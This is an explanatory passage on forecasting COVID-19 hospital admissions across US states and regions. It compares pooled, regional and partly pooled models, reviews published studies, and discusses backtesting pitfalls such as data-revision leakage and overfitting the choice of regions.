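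In the test on late 2022, the 13-billion-parameter version chose the correct trend category out of five in 56% of one-week forecasts and 46% of three-week forecasts. The best of the simpler models got 47% and 38%. The simpler models received only numbers, without the text about policies and variants, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the additional information. The test also didn't include a version trained on a single state, which would have had fewer than 90 weekly examples for billions of parameters.

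The states with the best and worst forecasts one week ahead also had the best and worst forecasts three weeks ahead. The error score averaged 0.90 nationally. It was lowest in Utah (0.41), Iowa (0.49) and Idaho (0.53) and highest in Delaware (1.69), Wyoming (1.53) and Vermont (1.49).

Du and colleagues found the forecasts reliable on the West Coast, in the Southeast and around the Great Lakes, where states' trends were similar to each other and matched the national trend. They suggest that regional differences in behaviour may explain the diverging trends in the Northeast and Midwest. They did not build region-specific models but propose them for future research.

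However, individual states' scores don't consistently follow region. Wyoming had one of the worst scores in the country, while neighbouring Utah and Idaho had two of the best. Iowa is in the Midwest and borders South Dakota, one of the states that Du and colleagues name as diverging. A model for the northern Rockies would combine states that the national model already forecast well with one it forecast poorly, and Wyoming's few admissions would have little influence on the regional parameters. If Wyoming needs different treatment, a partly pooled model that gives the state its own coefficients seems better than a model shared with its neighbours.

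These state results come from the 2024 preprint and cover only 16 weeks, which contain one decline and one rise. That is too few to distinguish a state that always diverges from one that happened to diverge that autumn. The published version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), extends the test to 19 months and again reports better performance than existing models across the 50 states.

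### Adding up forecasts for smaller areas

A forecaster can also forecast a state's counties separately and add up the results. Gopalakrishnan, Pethe and colleagues (2021), in *Globally local*, tested this with cases and deaths up to August 2020. They fitted the same compartmental model to each state, to clusters of counties within states, and to each county. They always estimated the parameters separately for each area, so the comparison tests the effect of area size but not of pooling.

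Forecasting state cases directly at state level produced errors about 30% higher than adding up forecasts for counties or clusters. County and cluster forecasts gave similar results. For deaths, the geographic scale made little difference in the first two weeks.

Adding up local forecasts works better than forecasting the state total when parts of a state are moving in opposite directions. Suppose weekly cases have risen from 80 to 120 in one county and fallen from 240 to 120 in another. The state total has fallen by a quarter, from 320 to 240, and if it keeps falling at that rate, it will be 135 in two weeks. If each county continues its own trend instead, the first will have 270 cases and the second 30, for a total of 300. The state-level forecast is less than half of that because the total hides the growing outbreak. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that different parts of a state dominated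 its case count at different times.

Data errors may also explain some of the difference. In California and Washington, a large spike in the reported numbers distorted the state-level forecasts but not the summed cluster forecasts. Cleaning the data by hand might have made the state-level forecasts more accurate and reduced the gain from using counties.

For hospital admissions, the gain would also depend on how noisy the local counts are. Counties have far fewer admissions than cases, and the model fitted county data less closely than state data even for cases. Clusters seem the safer choice, since they were almost as accurate as counties in this test.

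Grouping counties by their social characteristics has shown less benefit. In *Integrating County-Level Socioeconomic Data for COVID-19 Forecasting in the United States*, Lucic, Ghazzai and colleagues (2021) sorted counties into nine groups by population, race, age and economic output, on the theory that similar people behave similarly. One group contained large, diverse cities and their suburbs throughout the country, another contained counties with a Black majority, and another contained only counties in Hawaii.

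For each group, they added up the cases and fitted an ARIMA model to the latest 56 days, refitting it every two weeks from spring to autumn 2020. The model had the same form for every group, but its coefficients were fitted separately. They compared it with a random walk that repeats the weekly reporting pattern. Over the first seven days of each forecast, ARIMA had the lower average error for cases in seven of the nine groups. Its average error was 6.4 cases per 100,000 people in counties with a Native American majority, which had about 750,000 residents in total, and 1.2 in the group of mostly White counties, which had 79 million.

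That comparison tests ARIMA rather than the grouping. A better test of the grouping is the national forecast that Lucic and colleagues made by adding up the forecasts for the nine groups. It was almost as accurate as an ARIMA model fitted directly to the national total, so the grouping did not evidently improve the national forecast.

This seems to conflict with the benefit Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found from adding up smaller areas, but the two studies divided the country differently. Counties in the same part of a state tend to have their waves at about the same time. Lucic and colleagues argue that Los Angeles resembles Manhattan more than it does rural Imperial County, also in southern California. That may be true of how people live, but New York had a severe wave in spring 2020, when the outbreak in Los Angeles was much smaller. Combining the two places in one series hides this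 difference in timing, which a regional forecast should capture. Groups like these might still be useful for sharing coefficients, as long as each place keeps its own series.

### Dividing up a state forecast, and a hospital that avoided it

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also tried the reverse, forecasting a large area and dividing the result among its counties by population. This produced larger percentage errors than fitting a model to each county, and the table shows by what factor.

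| Method | Cases, week 1 | Cases, week 4 | Deaths, week 1 | Deaths, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a state forecast | 3.3 | 2.3 | 20.6 | 8.9 |
| Divide a cluster forecast | 1.8 | 1.6 | 8.1 | 3.7 |

These ratios are a strong argument against dividing a state forecast among counties by population, but they exaggerate the benefit of local modelling, especially for deaths. The forecasts were of cumulative deaths, which change little in a week. Suppose a county's total rises from 100 deaths to 105 in a week. Repeating the earlier figure of 100 as the forecast gives an error of 5%. If the state's total at the end of that week is 10,000 and the county has 2% of the state's population, dividing even a perfect state forecast by population gives the county 200 deaths, an error of 90%.

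Using the county's share of past deaths removes most of that error. If the state has had 9,600 deaths so far, the county's share is 1.04%, and the same state forecast gives it 104 deaths. A planner who has only a state forecast is better off splitting it among counties by their recent shares of the outcome. This starts each county at about the right level, though it still fails when a county's trend differs from the state's.

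Tampa General Hospital in Florida used the county-level version from April 2020. The team forecast cases in Hillsborough County and assumed that 35% of them would need a hospital bed and that 10% of those patients would need intensive care. In June, with cases rising quickly, the hospital had to decide whether to cancel operations and build a 40-bed overflow unit. The model forecast that demand for intensive care would peak on 26 July and stay within capacity. The hospital kept performing operations and didn't build the unit, and demand stayed below the county's capacity of about 350 intensive care beds.

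The forecasts were useful, but their reported error of 5.9% makes the model look better at predicting COVID-19 patient numbers than it was. The figure is for one-week-ahead forecasts of all intensive care patients, including those without COVID-19, whose numbers the team estimated from a recent average. If 250 of 300 patients don't have COVID-19 and that number is forecast correctly, a 30% error in the forecast for the other 50 produces only a 5% error in the total.

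Gopalakrishnan and colleagues estimate that the error would have been almost 20% with a state-level model, multiplying 5.9% by 3.3, the ratio for cases in the table. That ratio doesn't apply to a total that includes patients with other illnesses. They also assume that the hospital would have divided the state forecast by population. A fairer alternative would have been a model that shared parameters across Florida's counties but used Hillsborough's own cases as input, which the hospital didn't try.

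## Building a regional model and checking that it is better

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of pooling for state admissions, so a forecaster who suspects that some states need their own parameters has to run one. Before looking at results, the forecaster should write down what the forecast is for, which regions the model will use and which score will be used to compare the models. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting the regions until the regional model scores better.

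### Start from the decision

Suppose a hospital can prepare extra beds at a cost of $C$ each and loses $L$ for every patient who needs a bed and doesn't get one. One more bed costs $C$ whatever happens, but it saves $L$ only if demand exceeds the number of beds already prepared. The hospital should keep adding beds until $L$ times the probability of a shortage has fallen to $C$. The best number of beds is therefore the forecast quantile at level

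$$\tau = 1 - \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a hospital pays $1,000 for each bed it prepares and loses $5,000 for each bed it lacks, it should prepare for the 0.8 quantile of the forecast. Preparing ten beds too few costs $40,000 more than preparing exactly the right number, while preparing ten too many costs $10,000 more. The forecaster should then compare the models at the 0.8 quantile as well as on the WIS, which averages over many quantile levels that this hospital doesn't use.

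A state or federal agency may instead have a fixed supply to share out, and then it mostly needs to know how demand will compare across places. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) imagined a national stock of 15,000 units of a medical resource, with each new patient needing one. They divided the stock among the states according to each model's forecasts, then counted the unmet need that a perfect division would have avoided.

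For admissions on 3 January 2022, the JHUAPL-Bucky model had the second-best average WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation. Allocating supplies by its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, and too little to Florida and California. Over 13 weeks of the Omicron wave, allocations based on the Hub ensemble left an average of 389 avoidable unmet needs, compared with 464 when the stock was divided among states in proportion to population. No individual model did better than the population rule, so an agency that allocates supplies should include that rule when it tests models.

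### Draw the regions in advance

The ten regions of the federal health department are an obvious first choice. They weren't drawn to suit a forecasting model, so they can't be overfitted to past errors. They also differ in their COVID-19 seasons. In *Estimated COVID-19 Periodicity* (Rose, Paden and colleagues, 2025), 77% of the Southeast's positive tests from October 2020 to September 2024 fell in July–September or December–February. In Region 8, which runs from North Dakota to Utah, the share was 54%, just above the 50% that an even spread would give.

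However, the gap between regions was smaller in the last two of those years, when the shares ranged from 56% to 72%. Some federal regions also combine very different states, such as New Mexico and Louisiana, or Arizona and Hawaii.

Latitude may be a better guide to the season. In *Spatial patterns and environmental influences of COVID-19 outbreaks, post-Omicron*, Stamper and Baker (2026) found from emergency department visits between April 2022 and March 2025 that southern states tended to have larger summer peaks, while states above 39 degrees north had larger winter peaks on average. Latitude was also linked to how concentrated a state's outbreaks were, but that link was no longer statistically significant in 2024–25, after a large winter wave in the north. Adding latitude to a pooled model as a state feature is easy and avoids drawing a line between north and south.

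Hospital referral areas are based on where patients go for care. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Research Methods* describes 306 referral regions, which group places by where most of their Medicare patients went for major heart procedures. It also describes 3,436 smaller service areas, most with a single hospital. These areas suit a health department planning beds and transfers within its state. They are less useful for Hub forecasts, which cover whole states. COVID-19 patients also may not travel as heart patients do.

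The exact boundaries may not matter much. In *Quantifying the impact of hospital catchment area definitions on hospital admissions forecasts*, Meakin and Funk (2024) forecast admissions to English hospital trusts from local cases, using six maps of where each trust's patients came from. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the relative WIS was 0.84 for a map that sent patients to the nearest hospital and 1.53 for one that ignored geography. The other four scored between 0.92 and 0.96. The map that ignored geography did badly mainly on four dates between October and December 2020, when local trends differed. From January, when cases were falling across most of England, all six did about equally well.

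The remaining option is to group states whose past waves looked alike. This comes closest to what a regional model needs, but the groups may not last. Wu and Sha (2021), in *Pattern Recognition of the COVID-19 Pandemic in the United States*, clustered states by their daily case counts in three phases of 2020. In spring, New York was its own cluster. In summer, California, Texas and Florida formed one cluster and all the other states another. From October, California was alone, and Texas and Florida were grouped with Illinois and Ohio. Regional models fitted to the summer clusters would have had the wrong groups by autumn.

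Raw counts probably cause part of this instability, because they separate the most populous states from the rest whatever the shape of their waves. Clustering on weekly growth avoids that problem. Places with similar waves are also not always neighbours. *Charting the spatial dynamics of early SARS-CoV-2 transmission in Washington state* reports a correlation of 0.98 between weekly case rates in Clark and Spokane counties, which are far apart.

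A reasonable plan is to test the federal regions first, and clusters only if the same groups of states appear in at least two waves before the test period.

### Fit one model three ways

The pooled, regional and partly pooled versions should differ only in how states share coefficients. For example, splitting the Hub's six-coefficient pooled autoregression into ten regions gives 60 coefficients in both the regional and the partly pooled versions. All three versions should use the same inputs, transformation and weeks of data, and each should give every state its own error variance. If only the regional version includes wastewater data, any improvement in its forecasts might come from that data rather than from the regional split.

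The forecaster should also score the Hub baseline and the Hub ensemble on the same forecasts. A regional version isn't useful if it beats the national one but is less accurate than the baseline, which carries last week's number forward.

The forecaster can also check the regional version by assigning states to regions at random, keeping the number of states in each region the same, and refitting it. If the real map is irrelevant, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random maps. If several random maps do just as well as the real one, any gain comes from having more coefficients, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer these regions.

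### Regional forecasts in New Mexico and Wisconsin

Two states had regional forecasts in autumn 2020, but neither project compared regional parameters with shared ones. In *How New Mexico Leveraged a COVID-19 Case Forecasting Model*, Castro, Shelley and colleagues (2021) forecast occupied beds, rather than admissions, for New Mexico and its five health regions.

The model multiplied case forecasts by the recent ratio of new admissions to new cases, which was the same for every region because admissions data were available only for the whole state. It then simulated how long patients would stay and rescaled each region's forecast to match the past week's observed numbers. The model's main parameters were the same for every region. Before rescaling, they worked best for the Central region and consistently gave forecasts that were too high in the Southeast.

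The table shows results for inpatient beds from 29 forecasts made between 1 September and 9 December 2020. The error is the total miss as a percentage of total occupied beds, and coverage is for 90% intervals.

| Weeks ahead | Error, whole state | Error, Central region | Error, Northeast region | Coverage, whole state | Coverage, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 54% |
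| 2 | 24% | 27% | 42% | 80% | 69% |
| 3 | 31% | 38% | 58% | 87% | 70% |
| 4 | 33% | 49% | 67% | 88% | 60% |

Across all horizons, the error was 27.3% for the state and 40.0% for the regions. Regional errors can cancel out in a state total, so the lower state error doesn't show that a state forecast would have served the regions better. For example, if two regions each need 100 beds and the forecasts are 120 and 80, each forecast is off by 20% but their total is exactly right. A fair test would divide the state forecast among the regions by their recent shares and score the results against regional demand.

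The prediction intervals were a more serious weakness. In the one-week-ahead forecasts, fewer than half of the statewide outcomes fell inside intervals that should have contained 90% of them. The governor also reimposed a strict lockdown on 13 November, but the forecast of 25 November was still too high, probably because the lockdown's effect had not yet appeared in the data.

*Real-time estimation and forecasting of COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations* (Aravamuthan, Mandujano Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts for seven regions of Wisconsin in which hospitals and public health agencies coordinate emergency planning. The model predicted admissions up to a week ahead from the latest 28 days of data, allowing for a local trend and the day of the week. The test ran from 20 September to 6 December 2020.

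| Forecast period | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 76.2% | 90.5% |
| 3 days | 70.2% | 84.5% |
| 7 days | 68.9% | 84.7% |

The 50% intervals were too wide, while the 90% intervals were slightly too narrow for forecasts more than one day ahead. Most errors were therefore smaller than the intervals implied, but large errors were more common than they implied. A planner who relies on the upper end of the range would care more about the large errors.

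The Wisconsin forecasts had much better coverage than New Mexico's, but they reached only a week ahead and predicted a different quantity. Aravamuthan and colleagues reported no baseline, so a forecast that repeated last week's admissions might have done as well. They also averaged coverage over the seven regions, although the vast majority of admissions were in the Southeast.

### Backtest on the data of the day

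A backtest makes past forecasts again, one week at a time, without using anything that forecasters could not have known. For each Wednesday deadline in the test period, the steps are:

1. Load the admissions data as they stood that day, and do the same for every other input.
2. Fit all three versions, choosing any settings from earlier weeks only.
3. Forecast each state's admissions at every horizon and store the quantiles.

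When the last week is done, score every forecast against a single later version of the data, after most revisions have arrived.

The first step takes the most work, and researchers often skip it. Admission counts can change greatly after they are first reported. For their influenza forecasts, Ray and colleagues initially had a count of 43 admissions in Washington state for the week ending 7 October 2023, which a later revision cut to 4. *Back2Future* (2021) reports substantial revisions both to the digital signals that COVID-19 models use and to the outcomes they predict. Revisions may be a bigger problem for COVID-19 than for influenza. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), influenza admissions needed far fewer corrections than COVID-19 admissions.

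Revised data can account for all of a reported improvement, as with the 11% lower WIS that Aygün and colleagues reported for ERA compared with the Hub ensemble. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the same forecasts by how much the latest count available on the forecast date later changed. Here the relative WIS compares ERA with the ensemble instead of the baseline.

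| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate where the data were hardly revised, but ERA had a 31% lead where the revisions were largest, because it started from the corrected number. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that almost all of the gain came from the revisions. Matching the ensemble was still a good result, and a redesigned version of ERA later led the real-time rankings for COVID-19, influenza and RSV in 2025–26.

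Comparing the national and regional versions on revised data can be unfair, even if both get the same data. Suppose a state has a steady 100 admissions a week, but only 80 of the latest week's admissions have been reported by the forecast deadline. The regional version adds 0.9 of the latest weekly change to the latest count and forecasts 62. The national version adds 0.3 of the change and forecasts 74. With the revised count of 100, both forecast 100, so the backtest would hide that the regional version reacts more strongly to incomplete data.

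Public archives hold old versions of many of these data. If some are missing, the forecaster can repeat the comparison without the weeks that later changed most. Ray and colleagues did this for influenza by leaving out forecasts whose most recent count was later revised by ten or more admissions. This check is weaker because it leaves out the kind of bad data that the regional model will receive in live use.

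The forecaster should then split the scores by state, horizon and phase of the state's own wave. In New Zealand, real-time estimates near the peaks in hospitalisations often indicated that activity was still increasing. An average over the season would partly hide this error. But 50 states, four phases and four horizons make 800 comparisons, and about 40 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The forecaster should therefore judge the model by one score chosen in advance and use the rest to look for problems.

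### Count waves, not weeks

Suppose the backtest covers three waves and gives these average scores.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National model's WIS | 60 | 20 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Regional model's WIS | 50 | 22 | 19 | 30.3 |
| Difference | −10 | +2 | −1 | −3 |

The regional model's average WIS is 9% lower. However, the three differences vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of 6.2. The standard error of their average is

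$$\frac{6.2}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 3.6,$$

which is larger than the gain itself. With only three waves, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −18 to +13, so the regional model could easily be worse in the long run. Without the first wave, it would be worse by 0.5 on average.

Now suppose each wave lasted 12 weeks, with the same difference every week. A forecaster who treats the 36 weeks as independent gets a standard error of 0.86, and the gain looks highly significant because it is 3.5 times as large. Counting 50 states separately would reduce the standard error to 0.12. Neither calculation adds evidence, because a regional model whose coefficients happen to suit one wave's variant will do well for many weeks and in many states at once.

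Some statistical methods allow for correlation between nearby weeks, and Stamper and Baker used one in their analysis of emergency visits. These methods are better than assuming independence, but forecasters can't use them to learn how the models would do in a fourth wave.

The size of each wave also affects the apparent gain. In the example, the first wave contributes most of the gain, partly because its scores are three times as large. The ratios of regional to national WIS for the three waves are 0.83, 1.10 and 0.95, with a geometric mean of 0.95. Giving each wave equal weight therefore cuts the apparent gain from 9% to about 5%.

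Forecasters also need a rule for what counts as a wave. *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* describes one for US states in late 2020, which required the number of patients to exceed 5,000 and to be below half its peak both before and after the peak. That minimum would exclude most states today, so a threshold per resident would be more suitable. Forecasters can use such a rule to group the scores afterwards, but not to choose the training data, because nobody knows where the peak is until it has passed.

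If the average gain and the variation between waves stayed the same, establishing the gain would take about 20 waves. Rose and colleagues found two peaks a year in most regions, so this would take about ten years, and the virus and the data would have changed by then. Forecasters therefore have to choose between models before the evidence is conclusive.

### Errors that produce false wins

Choosing the regions after seeing the errors is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose a forecaster tries ten maps, each with a true gain of zero and a standard error of 3.6. If their errors are independent, the best map will show a gain of about 5.5 on average, nearly twice the gain in the example. Choosing the better model separately for each state also exaggerates the gain. In the English study, the map that ignored geography was the worst overall, yet it ranked first for about 30% of hospital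 trusts.

A false improvement of this kind usually disappears in the next wave. Another sign of one is a regional map that is hard to justify except by its results, such as one that moves a single state out of its region. To avoid this problem, modellers can choose the map using early waves and test it on later ones.

When revised data leak into a test, the model's gains are concentrated in weeks with large revisions, as ERA's were. Holiday weeks deserve a close look because late reports are common then. Forecasts for the week of 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of ERA's lead. Other inputs can leak information too. One of the better maps in Meakin and Funk's study used COVID-19 admissions up to May 2021, although the forecasts ended in April. They note that its advantage might be different if forecasters had to estimate the map as the epidemic unfolded.

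Tuning on the test wave means trying several settings, such as how quickly to discount old data, and reporting the one that scores best on that wave. The model then does well in that wave and noticeably worse in the waves before and after. Small changes to the setting may also remove the gain. ERA's rolling six-week selection avoided this error, but its backtest had a separate flaw because the data contained later revisions.

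The national average can improve even if forecasts get worse in most states. Suppose the regional model reduces the WIS from 200 to 180 in one large state but raises it from 10 to 12 in nine small ones. The average falls from 29.0 to 28.8, although forecasts are 20% worse in nine of the ten states. Publishing each state's WIS ratio shows where forecasts got worse.

The best protection against all of these errors is to make the forecasts in real time. A team can run the regional version alongside the national one for a wave, store its forecasts each Wednesday and score them later. Bracher and Funk recommend this kind of prospective test for the Hubs in general.

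### Rules for live use

Until the evidence is strong, blending the two versions is safer than switching between them. One workable rule is to start with a weight of 0.25 on the regional version. After each completed wave, the team raises the weight by 0.25 if the regional version had the lower WIS and lowers it by 0.25 if it didn't, keeping it between 0 and 0.75. In the three-wave example, the weight would go to 0.50, back to 0.25 and then to 0.50. A team that always switched to the winner of the last wave would have used the worse model in both the second and third waves.

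These weights are a matter of judgement, but changing them only between waves avoids overreacting to a few bad weeks. Errors in neighbouring weeks are similar, so three bad weeks in a row are weak evidence against a model. Similarly, CDC notes that individual models in the Hub sometimes beat the ensemble, but that it is difficult to predict when.

A complete switch to the regional version needs more support. If the two versions were equally good, the regional one would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning four waves out of four. Four wins might be enough if the regional version also does better on the score tied to the decision and there is a plausible reason why the region differs.

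A new variant can make regional history misleading. When one is spreading quickly, the team should shift weight from the regional version to a pooled version fitted to recent weeks, and widen the intervals. The team could do this once a new variant has passed a quarter of national samples and is still growing. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a hub where teams estimate current variant shares, and a public dashboard that compares the estimates with later data.

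State figures for variant shares are often too noisy for this purpose. Rose and colleagues found that the number of high-quality sequences fell from more than 40,000 a week in 2021 to fewer than 1,000 in 2023. A state that supplies 2% of 1,000 samples has only 20, so an estimated share of 25% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Variant shares also won't give warning of every wave. In the late-summer waves of 2023 and 2024, several variants circulated together and none became dominant. The team should therefore also reduce the regional weight if forecast errors start to rise in many states at once.

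To notice such misses, the team can count, for each state and horizon, how many outcomes in the latest 12 weeks fell outside the 80% interval. About two or three misses are normal. If errors were independent, about one state in 50 would have six or more by chance, so that many misses in a single state may mean little, but the same result in five states is reason to act. If the misses fall on both sides of the interval, it is probably too narrow.

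Intervals that are too narrow are fairly easy to correct. The team can multiply the distance between each quantile and the median by a factor that would have given the right coverage in recent months. Twelve weeks of data from one state are too few to estimate that factor well, so it is better to use data from several states with similar numbers of admissions.

Users need to know when their state's forecast is weak, and a wide band on a chart may not make that clear. CDC sorts weekly admission rates into five levels, from very low to very high, based on past seasons. A forecaster can give the probability that a state will reach the high level in two weeks, which is easier to act on than 23 quantiles. If a state's forecasts haven't beaten the baseline at the longer horizons over the last two waves, the team should stop publishing those horizons for that state.

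A short note beside the forecast can explain its limits. For a small state with late reports, it might read: "Five of the last 12 results fell outside our 80% range. Recent counts are incomplete, so the apparent decline may not be real. Plan for the upper end of the range."
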